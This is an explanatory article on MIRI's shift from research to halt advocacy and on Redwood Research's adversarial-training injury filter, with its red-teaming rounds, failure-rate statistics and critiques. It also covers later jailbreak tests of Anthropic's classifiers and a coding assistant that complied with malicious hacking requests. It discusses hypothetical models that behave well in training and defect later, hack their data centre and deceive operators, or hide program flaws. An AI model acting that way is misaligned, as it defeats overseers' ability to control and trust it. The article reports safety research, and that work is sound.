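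It has also commented on draft standards from the US standards agency, NIST, and took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. In another paper, it compared four ways governments might respond to rapidly improving AI and judged that only a halt kept the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. This work comes from a team whose organisation had already decided to campaign for a halt. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced a MIRI paper on the tools for slowing AI in his newsletter, *Import AI 421*, he told readers that the title of MIRI's forthcoming book showed where the organisation was coming from. The drafts are still useful, because a reader who doubts that a halt is necessary can examine whether the proposed inspections would work.

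### The agent foundations team leaves

The same pessimism ended MIRI's oldest line of research. At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group that would use MIRI's charitable status and raise its own money. They decided against both but did not say why.

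MIRI could have afforded to keep the team, since it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, but it withdrew support because its leaders thought progress was too slow. Neither that explanation nor the team's departure is evidence that the ideas were wrong. Sabien called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

One team member, Demski (2024), gave a less diplomatic account in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to keep working on the tiling agents problem and had set up a page where people could pay him directly.

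Demski also had the impression that secrecy slowed MIRI's research down significantly, because people who work in secret get less feedback. Soares had expected it to speed the research up considerably. Demski added that people at MIRI had always had the idea that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. He is one person, writing shortly after losing his job, but he had little reason to exaggerate a drawback of his own past work.

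Several readers thought MIRI was throwing away research capacity it would need later. One argued that the point of a halt is to use the extra time, so MIRI should fund research on problems that someone will eventually have to solve. Even if smarter people do that work in the future, they would benefit from having as much of it as possible to start from. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though the employee personally thought it was good that the work existed.

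This reply addresses the charge that MIRI had abandoned alignment, but not the argument about using the time well. If MIRI's own plan succeeds, slow research becomes more valuable, because it might then have decades to produce results.

Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The reader concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and choose their topics, than in an organisation that had lost hope in their work. The reader was helping the team look for such an institution, though the team had not yet settled on a leader or a shared agenda. The split may therefore have harmed the field less than it first appeared to, provided that the researchers found funding.

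### The book and the donors

MIRI's biggest project after the change was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank, to Steve Bannon, former adviser to Donald Trump.

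Reviews were polarised. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk magazine, pointed out that Yudkowsky's early writing had assumed hand-coded AI and that he had been sceptical of neural networks for years. The book is about neural networks but reaches the same conclusion. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares were unable to change their minds. She also argued that training on human writing might give modern systems human values, which would weaken MIRI's case.

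Sabien replied that Yudkowsky's case never depended on how developers would build AI. He said that with any method, it is far easier to make a very capable system that doesn't care about people than one that does, and that neural networks make matters worse because nobody designs their inner workings. This position is coherent, but it doesn't really answer Collier's point about human writing. A system trained largely on human text could turn out to care about people more than a hand-coded one would, or it could learn to imitate caring without caring. Finding out which is true requires evidence about actual systems.

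According to MIRI (2025), several members of the US Congress said the book had a valuable influence on their thinking, and MIRI's conversations with policymakers had become more productive within a year. MIRI was asking for donations when it reported this, and it admitted that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

The change of direction also put MIRI's income in doubt, because it didn't know whether people who had paid for mathematics would pay for campaigning. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Many of its old supporters stayed. About 350 people gave, and the 155 returning donors among them provided 62% of the direct donations. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the target, and Moskovitz's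 much larger gift followed.

### Was MIRI the right organisation for this?

MIRI has admitted that it is fairly new to policy and probably making mistakes. US tax law restricts lobbying by charities, which limits what MIRI can do directly, and it relies on allied groups for much of that work.

In its communications strategy, MIRI rejected the advice to be diplomatic and work through compromise. It reasoned that many other organisations already do this, that audiences recognise political manoeuvring, and that only the full message could persuade governments to take such a drastic step. The strategy makes sense for the public but is riskier with officials, who may need a small first measure they can defend to their colleagues.

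Some critics doubted MIRI's ability to argue in public. One commenter on the 2025 fundraiser complained that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI respond to criticism with anger and contempt, which would do more damage in advocacy than it did in research. Others wanted MIRI to answer its best-informed opponents, and warned that those opponents would otherwise tell Congress that MIRI wasn't credible. Another reader thought MIRI should focus on undecided officials, because they would ask different questions from people who had argued about alignment for years. But those officials also hear from other technical experts, so MIRI can't avoid the informed critics for long.

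MIRI's pessimism may also put people off technical work. A commenter on the strategy update predicted that MIRI would discourage researchers without gaining much political influence. This is a serious risk because so few people work on the foundations of alignment. MIRI had warned that giving up would be a mistake, and some of its people continued doing research after they left. A former manager of its communications team left early in 2026 to work on technical alignment full time. But it would be very hard to count the people who stayed out of the field because of MIRI's message.

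### MIRI in 2026

MIRI has not returned to alignment research at close to its former scale. Its former communications manager stressed that MIRI never stopped this research completely, but declined to say how many people still worked on it. At the end of 2025, MIRI reported doing "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance.

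MIRI now does much of its work in public. *Announcing* (2026) introduced MIRI's AI StopWatch, which publishes daily AI news and commentary. It covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes readers who come for the other subjects will take more interest in its main concern. MIRI also published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and its governance team had six papers accepted at a machine learning workshop.

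By then MIRI's subject had become far more prominent. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, which is close to the off switch that MIRI had asked for. Later that year, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control, AI chief executives and over a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. MIRI took this as a sign that the global conversation had begun. One reader had predicted in 2024 that a halt would need a frightening incident, and that MIRI's advocacy would make little difference after that. Bourgon would answer that somebody had to prepare the arguments and treaty drafts beforehand. No government has yet agreed to a halt, so neither view has been properly tested.

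## What did Redwood Research's injury-filter project do, and what did it measure?

In August 2021, while MIRI was still looking for a replacement for its 2017 programme, Redwood Research began trying to stop an existing language model from making one kind of mistake. It later published the results.

The team built a filter that was very reliable on ordinary stories, mostly because they set it to be extremely cautious. Adversarial training, the method Redwood most wanted to test, made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, but it roughly doubled the time people needed to deliberately find a failure.

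### A new organisation

Redwood started in 2021 to do applied alignment research, which meant testing theorists' ideas on real models. Ziegler, who came from OpenAI's alignment team, led the injury-filter project. Christiano suggested the project and advised on it.

According to Shlegeris (2021), *Redwood Research's current project*, the full-time technical team had six members, including Shlegeris. After the paper came out, Ziegler told Filan in the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that Redwood had about 12 technical staff and some interns. By then a second team was studying the inner workings of neural networks. Open Philanthropy followed its first grants with another $10.7 million over 18 months for general support, so the grants don't show what the filter cost.

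### What Redwood hoped to learn

Ziegler, following Christiano, divides alignment into two problems. The first, which worried OpenAI, is that people may be unable to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Redwood worked on the second problem, which would remain even if people could judge every action perfectly. Careful judgement is slow and expensive, so nobody can apply it to hundreds of millions of actions once a system is in use. If a single action can cause an irreversible disaster, the system has to get every action right without anyone checking.

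The team was especially worried about a system that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Such a system could wait to misbehave until it had clear evidence that training was over. It could also misbehave at random, so rarely that it probably never would in training but almost certainly would at some point in use. Adversarial training is meant to deal with both kinds of misbehaviour before anyone relies on the system.

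Injuries in stories were a good stand-in for catastrophes. Whether a sentence describes an injury depends on its meaning, so no simple program can check for it. The same is probably true of the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers. But most people can recognise an injury without special training.

If a team could train a model never to make this mistake, the same techniques might later prevent much worse ones. Shlegeris thought, more modestly, that Redwood's techniques might be early steps towards the ones people would eventually need, or at least a baseline for judging cleverer methods.

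His first goal was a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, good enough that nobody could find a story opening for which the system had a noticeable chance of describing an injury. Once the team no longer knew of any unsafe outputs, it planned to offer a bounty to anyone who found one, but it never reached that point.

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines. Shlegeris didn't know how many nines to aim for, but suggested choosing enough that the team would have to invent something new. Christiano had in mind something like ten to thirty nines.

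### The story writer and the filter

Redwood used a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about characters from books, films and games. The system worked like this:

1. It took three sentences from a story.
2. A language model, the generator, wrote one more sentence.
3. The classifier read all four sentences and gave a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury.
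4. If the score was above a chosen threshold, the system threw the sentence away and asked for another. It gave up after 100 attempts.

The generator was a version of GPT-Neo, a public model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which Redwood trained further on the stories. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, another public model, with 304 million parameters.

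Redwood had also planned to train the generator to avoid injuries, so that it would no longer need the filter. The team later decided this step mattered less than it had thought and left it out of the paper.

The team had picked the generator's training stories in alphabetical order, so most of them were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character in a story had to give his name, the generator wrote "Alex" about 70% of the time. Ziegler admitted to Filan that the random tests might therefore cover only a narrow range of injuries. A weaker generator may also have made it easier for the filtered system to match the unfiltered one.

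### Labels and the threshold

Redwood hired contractors to label each four-sentence snippet as injurious, not injurious or unsure. A snippet counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, the last sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, but damage to robots and skeletons didn't.

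The first training set had 166,210 snippets. Redwood had favoured violent stories, but only about 10% of the snippets were injurious, so it repeated those up to five times in training. It also treated snippets labelled "unsure" as injurious, to make the classifier cautious.

Any filter can avoid mistakes by rejecting everything, so Redwood needed to measure how much filtering reduced the quality of the text. It showed contractors pairs of continuations, one from the filtered system and one from the unfiltered generator, and asked which was better. If contractors preferred the filtered system's continuation 50% of the time, filtering had not reduced quality. The team then chose the strictest threshold at which it could be confident that this figure stayed above 48%.

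At that threshold, the system rejected any sentence the classifier scored above roughly 0.002, which was between 50% and 60% of the sentences the generator proposed. Contractors still preferred the filtered version a little over 49% of the time.

The filter could be this strict without losing much quality because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler agreed that quality would probably suffer more on a task with few good moves, such as the board game Go. Shlegeris had also noticed that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so on most openings it is easy to be safe without losing quality. Strict thresholds are therefore worth trying first on other tasks, but Redwood's result doesn't show how much they would reduce quality there.

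### Three rounds of attack

Redwood then looked for injurious snippets that the classifier wrongly classified as safe. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets themselves while seeing the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 0.05, if they still thought it described an injury. This produced 1,492 examples.

In the second round, the team used GPT-3, a much larger language model, to reword the first batch, and kept the versions that got past the classifier. Because the rewording often removed the injury, people then labelled these 12,514 snippets and found only about a fifth of them injurious. The method still saved time, because people can check a sentence much faster than invent one.

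For the third round, Redwood gave contractors existing violent snippets and a rewriting tool that showed which words seemed to matter most to the classifier and suggested replacements. The contractors produced 4,904 rewrites. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything it had collected.

The contractors could write sentences that the generator would almost never produce. Redwood allowed this partly for convenience and partly because a future system might deliberately look for gaps in its filter. A developer would then want to know about every gap, however unlikely it looked.

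Shlegeris had a good argument that software can't fully replace people in searching for the classifier's mistakes. If a second model were good at spotting those mistakes, the team could add it to the filter, and would then have to find the mistakes that both models make. People are too slow to check every sentence when the filter is in use, so what they notice can't simply become part of the filter.

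To compare the rounds of attack fairly, Redwood trained four classifiers on the same number of snippets. The first classifier's snippets all came from ordinary stories. For each of the others, the team replaced some of those snippets with examples from one more round of attack.

### What the filter missed in ordinary stories

The in-distribution failure rate is how often a system fails on ordinary, randomly drawn inputs that nobody designed to make it fail. To measure it, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent ones. At least two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled any disagreement. The labellers judged 2,447 snippets (2.4%) to be injurious.

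The table gives the results for all four classifiers. The last column comes from the first version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, and the other figures are the same in both versions.

| Training data | Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered text | Estimated failure rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 0.0030% |
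| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 0.0049% |
| Plus reworded attacks | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 0.0034% |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 0.0022% |

The first classifier was trained without any attacks and did as well as the others. The strict threshold therefore explains the low failure rate, and the adversarial training added nothing that the test could detect. The attacks also didn't make the classifier worse on ordinary stories, even though they had replaced more than a tenth of its ordinary training data.

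The classifier that went through all three rounds has the lowest estimated rate, but the team didn't claim this as an improvement. The confidence interval is 0 to 0.007% for the first classifier and 0 to 0.0056% for the last. The team thought these intervals were probably too narrow, because a few more misses on violent openings would have raised the estimates a lot.

Violent openings matter more because the system keeps trying sentences until the classifier accepts one. For a quiet opening, the classifier might accept the first sentence. In the middle of a sword fight, it might reject nine before accepting one, which gives it ten chances to let an injury through. A plain count over random snippets ignores this, so the team generated 100 continuations for each opening, measured the share the classifier accepted, and gave more weight to openings with a low share. An opening where it accepted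 one sentence in ten counted ten times as much as one where it accepted them all.

Of the four snippets that at least one classifier missed, Redwood judged only one to be clearly injurious. The last classifier caught that one but missed two others, a remark that someone hadn't looked well and a hint that a character had died in a past life. Ziegler later regretted defining injury so broadly, because it meant testing the classifier on sentences that people could reasonably disagree about.

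### How long it took to find a failure

Redwood also measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a snippet that beat the classifier. These are the figures from the revised version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
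| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed with the tool and slightly more than doubled the time they needed without it. The tool made them between one and a half and two times as fast.

The results Redwood announced in May 2022 made the tool look far more powerful. Redwood said that to find one failure of the first classifier by sampling ordinary sentences at random, someone would have to label about 30,000 of them, which would cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, which cost about $8. Redwood concluded that its attack was about a thousand times cheaper.

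A reader objected that this comparison was unfair, because a contractor without the tool would also find failures much faster than random sampling would. The calculation mostly shows that deliberately looking for failures is better than waiting for them, with or without the tool.

The first version of the paper compared contractors' work with and without the tool only in an informal test with one contractor. That person produced a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it, and Redwood reported a tenfold speed-up. Most of that advantage disappeared when more contractors took part. The revised figures deserve much more trust, because the original ratio relied on one person's single success without the tool. The tool might help more with finding blatant failures, as the team believes, but the team hasn't measured that.

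The revised figures also show that the doubling in difficulty didn't depend on the tool, something the first version had not tested. Both versions measured robustness only against the kinds of attack used in the classifier's training, so another kind might have worked much faster.

Other results suggest that the training did some good. The last classifier resisted most of the attacks that had beaten the earlier ones, while attacks that beat the last one worked almost as well on the others. So training seems to have fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also looked milder. Among ten attacks on the first classifier, the worst described the loss of a hand, while the worst of ten on the last one only implied that a character's father was dead. But a single researcher rated all 40 snippets in this comparison, and Redwood's own staff could produce worse failures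 than the contractors did.

One reader of the May announcement was disappointed that the time needed to beat the classifier had only doubled. The reader had hoped that unaided people would be unable to beat it, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. This seems right. Finding a failure took 26 minutes, and that time would have to double another twelve times to reach roughly a working year. Redwood replied that the classifier was still robust compared with ordinary models, which people can usually break with little effort. Someone who had worked on the project later beat another company's text classifier by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed Redwood's tools to beat this one. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", and the team judged them more harshly over the following months.

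The classifier's small size probably held it back. Redwood's researchers attributed many of the failures to the model's limited ability, and predicted that a larger model would do much better but still have the same basic problem. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), by researchers at FAR AI, supports the first part of that prediction. They found that language models became clearly more robust with size when they had adversarial training, but gained little from size when trained only on ordinary data. Redwood might therefore have measured a larger benefit from the same method with a bigger classifier, though the filter would still have been far from unbeatable.

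### How many samples does it take to prove that failures are rare?

Redwood couldn't tell its four classifiers apart on ordinary stories, even with 100,033 labelled snippets, because each missed only two or three. This problem is hard to avoid when failures are so rare.

At a failure rate of 0.003%, about one continuation in 33,000 fails. A system with that rate would still have a 37% chance of producing no failures in 33,000 continuations, so finding no injuries in a sample of that size doesn't show that the rate is lower.

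Suppose each continuation fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* in a row are clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough clean samples to bring this chance down to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, so a rate of 0.003% requires about 100,000 samples without a failure.

The test is harder to pass than this suggests. A system with a true failure rate of 0.003% will usually fail about three times in 100,000 samples. For a 90% chance of no failures, a system needs a true rate of about one in a million, nearly thirty times lower than the rate the tester wants to rule out. Redwood's first classifier had two misses among the roughly 73,000 sentences it accepted. Leaving aside the extra weight on violent openings, that rules out only rates above about 0.009%.

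Comparing two systems takes even more data. To reliably tell a rate of 0.0030% from one of 0.0022%, a tester would need about six million samples from each system. If adversarial training did slightly improve the last classifier, Redwood's test had almost no chance of detecting it.

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the target failure rate. At Redwood's estimate of $10,000 for 30,000 labels, 100,000 labels would cost about $33,000. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million times would take three million samples with no failures, at a cost of about $1 million. Showing ten nines of reliability (less than one failure in ten billion), the low end of what Christiano had in mind, would take thirty billion such samples and about $10 billion.

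These rates matter because companies use successful AI systems at enormous scale. A system with a failure rate of 0.003% would fail about 3,000 times in a hundred million outputs. That is tolerable when a failure is a description of an injury in fan fiction, but not when it is an irreversible disaster.

A second model could label billions of sentences, but it would have to miss almost no failures, and proving that would raise the same problem.

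Random sampling also covers only the situations that the tester samples from. Redwood gave the example of a model that misbehaves when it sees a valid record of Bitcoin transactions long enough to show that the year is 2030. Nobody can produce such a record today, so neither random sampling nor contractors could find the failure. Redwood wanted future researchers to let attackers describe a type of situation in which the model would fail, without having to construct an example.

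The team also hoped for ways to estimate very low failure rates without waiting for failures to occur, a problem ARC later worked on directly.

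## Why did Redwood end the project, and was the goal or the method at fault?

Redwood stopped because repairing the filter would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the team expected to learn faster on simpler tasks. Most of the filter's problems seem to have come from poor execution. But the simpler tasks also produced less progress than Redwood wanted, so the problem may have been too hard for the methods available at the time.

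### Two accounts of the same results

In May 2022 Redwood announced that adversarial training had made its classifier harder to beat without making it any worse on ordinary stories. It admitted that the training hadn't made the classifier better on those stories either, and thought this unsurprising because the attacks looked so different from random fan fiction. In September Ziegler, writing as dmz, also reported that the training hadn't reduced the failure rate on ordinary stories.

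The main change was the standard of comparison. In May Redwood compared the final classifier with the original one. In September Ziegler compared it with the project's original aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. The project had fallen well short of that aim, because random samples still contained failures and some of the remaining failures were blatant. In 40 minutes, a colleague found a violent passage that the classifier gave a 0.1% chance of containing an injury, about half the score needed for rejection. The passage opens peacefully, but a character dies at the start of its last sentence.

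After publishing the paper, the team also checked how much the classifier had learned from the attacks. It scored fewer than 1% of the tool-assisted rewrites kept out of training as more likely than not to be injurious, although contractors had labelled 79% of those in the training set as injurious. Ziegler thought the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. The system rejected sentences even when the classifier gave them a very low probability of being injurious, so adversarial training may have helped by slightly raising the scores of attacks, without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries in them.

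Ziegler wouldn't call the project a negative result, because Redwood had used small models, trained them on mild examples and rarely updated them. He concluded only that nobody should expect to make a model robust on a hard task "easily", meaning while making lots of mistakes.

That is a fair reading of this experiment, but it would be a poor general rule. Almost every failed experiment has flaws, so a method could keep failing for years without anyone counting the failures against it. Ziegler at least said what he would do differently, which gives later researchers something to test.

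Readers mostly welcomed the correction Redwood put at the top of the May post. One reader who later reviewed the project thought Redwood had learned from the episode and hadn't overstated its results in the same way since. Another thought the team had become too hard on itself, because leaving a task unfinished doesn't necessarily mean failing at it.

### What Ziegler would have changed

Ziegler wanted to train on the worst failures. Redwood had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, which is easiest to do by describing something that barely counts as an injury. In a typical example, a character only hints that she saw someone cut a throat the day before. The training data therefore included few blatant cases, so it isn't surprising that blatant failures survived. Redwood could have rewarded contractors for vivid injuries instead.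 If training on mild examples doesn't protect against severe ones, the choice of instructions looks like poor execution. Ziegler believed that it doesn't, but the team hadn't tested this and listed it as a question for its next project.

He would also have retrained the classifier much more often. Redwood retrained it only once while contractors were using the best attack tools, and many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. If the team had retrained after every small batch, the tricks would have stopped working and the contractors would have had to look for new ones.

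This second change raises a doubt about adversarial training itself. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning the signs of an artificial example. Such a classifier would be more likely to flag anything that resembled a known attack, but as fallible as before on everything else. Redwood could have continued until the attacks looked just like ordinary stories. But Ziegler expected the same difficulty with far more advanced systems, which may learn to resist whatever attacks people can devise without becoming safe in general. A team can overcome this problem in a small classifier by working harder, but it may be a flaw in adversarial training when the system can tell a test from real use.

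Ziegler's most important point was that Redwood had chosen the wrong task. If the classifier didn't understand that a sentence described an injury, it let the sentence through. He called this a failure of capability, not intent, since even a model "trying its best" would make the same mistake. Alignment researchers worry mostly about failures of intent, but Redwood's test couldn't distinguish them from failures of capability. Redwood could have improved its results considerably with a bigger model while learning very little about alignment.

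One reader tried the violent passage on GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 got it wrong when simply asked whether the text contained violence, but was much more reliable when asked to work through it sentence by sentence. Redwood's chief executive, who had written the passage, replied that it was unsurprising that a different model succeeded, because he had designed the attack for Redwood's classifier. The better test is how hard it is to find new failures in the other model. He was right that one passage proves little, but the result fits Ziegler's view that the classifier's main weakness was a lack of understanding.

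Ziegler wanted tasks on which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. His example was an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds the operators false information. No system does that by accident, and one with the right incentives can simply not do it. To bring the project closer to such tasks, he suggested that Redwood count only vividly described injuries as failures and train the model that writes the stories instead of a separate filter. A weak model would almost never describe an injury vividly by chance, and a capable one should know enough about injuries to leave them out.

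This would be a better experiment, but it assumes we can give a capable system the right incentives, which is a large part of the alignment problem. A story-writing model also has no hidden wish to hurt its characters, so successfully training it to avoid injuries wouldn't show that the same training works on a system that wants to misbehave and hides it.

Ziegler told Filan that Redwood should also have had a safety margin. He wished the team had kept its broad definition of injury for training but tested the classifier only on unmistakable injuries.

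After talking to Ziegler, an outside researcher suggested another change. If Redwood had picked a task where wrongly rejecting harmless text also matters, a strict threshold alone couldn't have produced a good result, and failures would have been common enough for the team to compare its methods. Redwood agreed that this might have been wise, but said its classifiers performed much the same at noticeably looser thresholds. A better test therefore probably wouldn't have revealed a large benefit of adversarial training on ordinary stories.

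### Why Redwood didn't try again

A reader asked Ziegler why Redwood was ending the project instead of making the fixes he had listed. He answered that the team thought it could learn faster in simpler settings for now. Changing the task definition and training the story writer would have meant starting over anyway.

The next tasks used failures that a short computer program could detect, so the team no longer had to wait for contractors. The team kept the requirement that the model never fail on any input, however strange. It wanted to know which search methods find failures best, how often a model needs updating, and whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones.

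An academic who advised Redwood on this follow-up later reported that the team stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted. The adviser thought the team should have been able to decide this after one or two months. Some of the delay came from the team not knowing earlier research well, and this included a few weeks stuck on a version of a well-known problem.

The follow-up is better evidence about the method than the injury filter was. It removed the vague definition and the slow human labelling, but progress was still disappointing, so it's harder to blame everything on the choice of task. It doesn't rule out adversarial training, because the adviser put part of the trouble down to inexperience. Redwood also left much of its research from this period unpublished, so outsiders can't easily judge how good the attempt was.

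### Should Redwood have known?

In March 2023 an anonymous group posted a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling the filter's failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make machine learning systems withstand deliberate attacks, with little success. On one standard test, the best image classifier known got fewer than half of the pictures right after an attacker had made barely visible changes to them.

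Redwood had also chosen a harder threat model, in which attackers could write whatever they liked instead of only making small changes to an existing text. The critics thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading more of the earlier research and talking to specialists. They partly blamed the failure on a shortage of senior machine learning researchers, since the most experienced person on the staff had spent four years at OpenAI.

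Researchers at FAR AI were also pessimistic about robustness. They argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that robustness research had made only modest progress despite a lot of attention, and that perhaps even superintelligent systems can't be made robust. They preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when AI systems have weaknesses. If they are right, Redwood's problem was too hard, and better execution would only have revealed this sooner.

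The commenter dan h thought the critics should have compared Redwood's work with text that people wrote to fool language models, a much closer match than altered photographs. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already collected such text. One defender of the project agreed that this comparison was closer, but strongly denied that Redwood had duplicated the earlier research. Dan h accepted this, and recalled that Redwood had begun with an easier task and aimed for much higher reliability.

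Another commenter believed that Redwood had meant to eliminate only failures in which the model already had the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Failing to flag a sentence that only a biologist would recognise as describing an injury wouldn't have counted. That goal would be much easier than general robustness, and more relevant to alignment. But the commenter thought the distinction had never become very clear in practice, and Redwood didn't use it in its published failure rates.

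The academic adviser gave the most useful defence, arguing that critics can make any ambitious project look doomed once it has failed. People had advised against several of the adviser's own projects that later succeeded. Most machine learning researchers would have called Redwood's goal infeasible, but the adviser didn't consider that a reason to avoid it. The adviser thought Redwood had failed in execution, because it took too long to see that its particular approaches were unlikely to work. The critics then clarified that they objected to Redwood's approach to the problem, not to the problem itself.

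The adviser also thought Redwood had attempted two difficult things at once. It wanted a model that would withstand any input, and it defined failure in a way that only people could judge. Redwood cared mostly about the first, so it should have begun with the simplest version of that problem.

Ziegler had told Filan that researchers who can check for failures automatically may come to depend on millions of checks that they won't have later. That's a good reason to work on human-judged failures eventually, but a much weaker reason to do so in a first project, when nobody knew whether the basic method worked and every attempt took weeks of human labour. Redwood itself later switched to tackling simpler problems first. However, the conference reviewers seem to have liked the human-judged failures best, so Redwood might have found a simpler project harder to publish.

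The adviser was not a neutral judge, but conceded points to the critics, above all on the neglect of earlier research. Redwood's chief executive also agreed that the organisation had produced too little research, and blamed this in substantial part on its structure and on management practices that weren't solid enough. The people involved and their critics largely agree that the execution was poor. They disagree about whether a better team would have reached the goal, and Redwood's results can't settle that. Lack of money doesn't appear to have been a cause, as Redwood's funding was growing at the time.

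### Redwood's later course

Ziegler told Filan that Redwood's second team, which worked on interpretability (studying networks from the inside), already had early findings that suggested new attacks on simple adversarially trained models. Interpretability then became a major focus. Redwood published a paper that even its critics found impressive, and temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers to apply the paper's methods more widely. The critics reported that by spring 2023 Redwood was moving away from this work too.

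Redwood then turned to ways of overseeing AI systems that may be working against their users. After their first paper on the subject, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, another Redwood researcher, came close to disbanding the organisation and considered joining AI companies instead. They discussed the decision in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

### Filters since 2025

AI companies have since used the basic design of Redwood's system commercially, with separate classifiers that check text going into or coming out of a language model. In early 2025, Anthropic described one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which blocks harmful requests and answers, such as those about making chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers mostly on examples that language models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden content, which avoided much of the human labelling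 that had slowed Redwood down. Anthropic also altered some examples to resemble known attacks, which is a form of adversarial training.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 artificial attack prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the protected one. The system made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased computing use by 23.7%. In a public contest that February, four of the 339 participants got past the safeguards at every level, one of them with a single general method.

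Anthropic reported on a successor in January 2026. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests and used about a fortieth as much compute as Anthropic's simpler comparison classifier. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody got the protected model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Part of the reduction in compute came from small classifiers that read the main model's internal state. Redwood had suggested something similar in May 2022, when it estimated that building the classifier into the story-writing model could reduce the extra compute for filtering to about 0.1%.

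Anthropic's filters are much harder to beat than Redwood's, which contractors with tools could fool in 26 minutes on average. But the two companies' measurements define failure differently. Redwood counted a single sentence hinting at a bruise as a failure, whereas Anthropic was mainly looking for a general method for extracting detailed, dangerous help on many questions. Ziegler had recommended a narrow definition of this kind. The models are also far more capable now, and the published figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from each change. Anthropic, which published the figures, also sells the product that the filters protect.

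Some safeguards do worse. In September 2026 researchers got Qoder, an AI coding assistant, to comply with 27 of 30 malicious hacking requests. Hacking requests are probably harder to screen than requests for weapons advice, because defenders and attackers of computer systems ask many of the same questions.

These results partly vindicate Redwood's goal. A filter can make attacks take skilled people much longer, with an overhead that companies accept, which many people would have doubted in 2022. But a 4.4% failure rate under attack is far from never failing, and Christiano had hoped for at least ten nines of reliability. The newer filters also mostly protect against human users who ask for forbidden information, which developers can describe in advance. Redwood was preparing for a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, perhaps once in a billion actions, for example by hiding a flaw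 in a program. Such a model's output might contain nothing that a filter for dangerous subjects would recognise.

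## What problem did ARC set in "eliciting latent knowledge", and where did the proposed solutions break?

Redwood's filter used only the text that a model produced. ARC's researchers wanted to find out what a model knows but leaves out of its output, even when people have no way to check it. In 2021 and 2022, for each of their own training methods, they could describe a situation in which it would fail. The main ideas that outsiders sent to a prize contest failed in similar ways. These failures don't show that the problem is insoluble, because ARC rejected any method that could fail in even one plausible situation.

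### A new organisation

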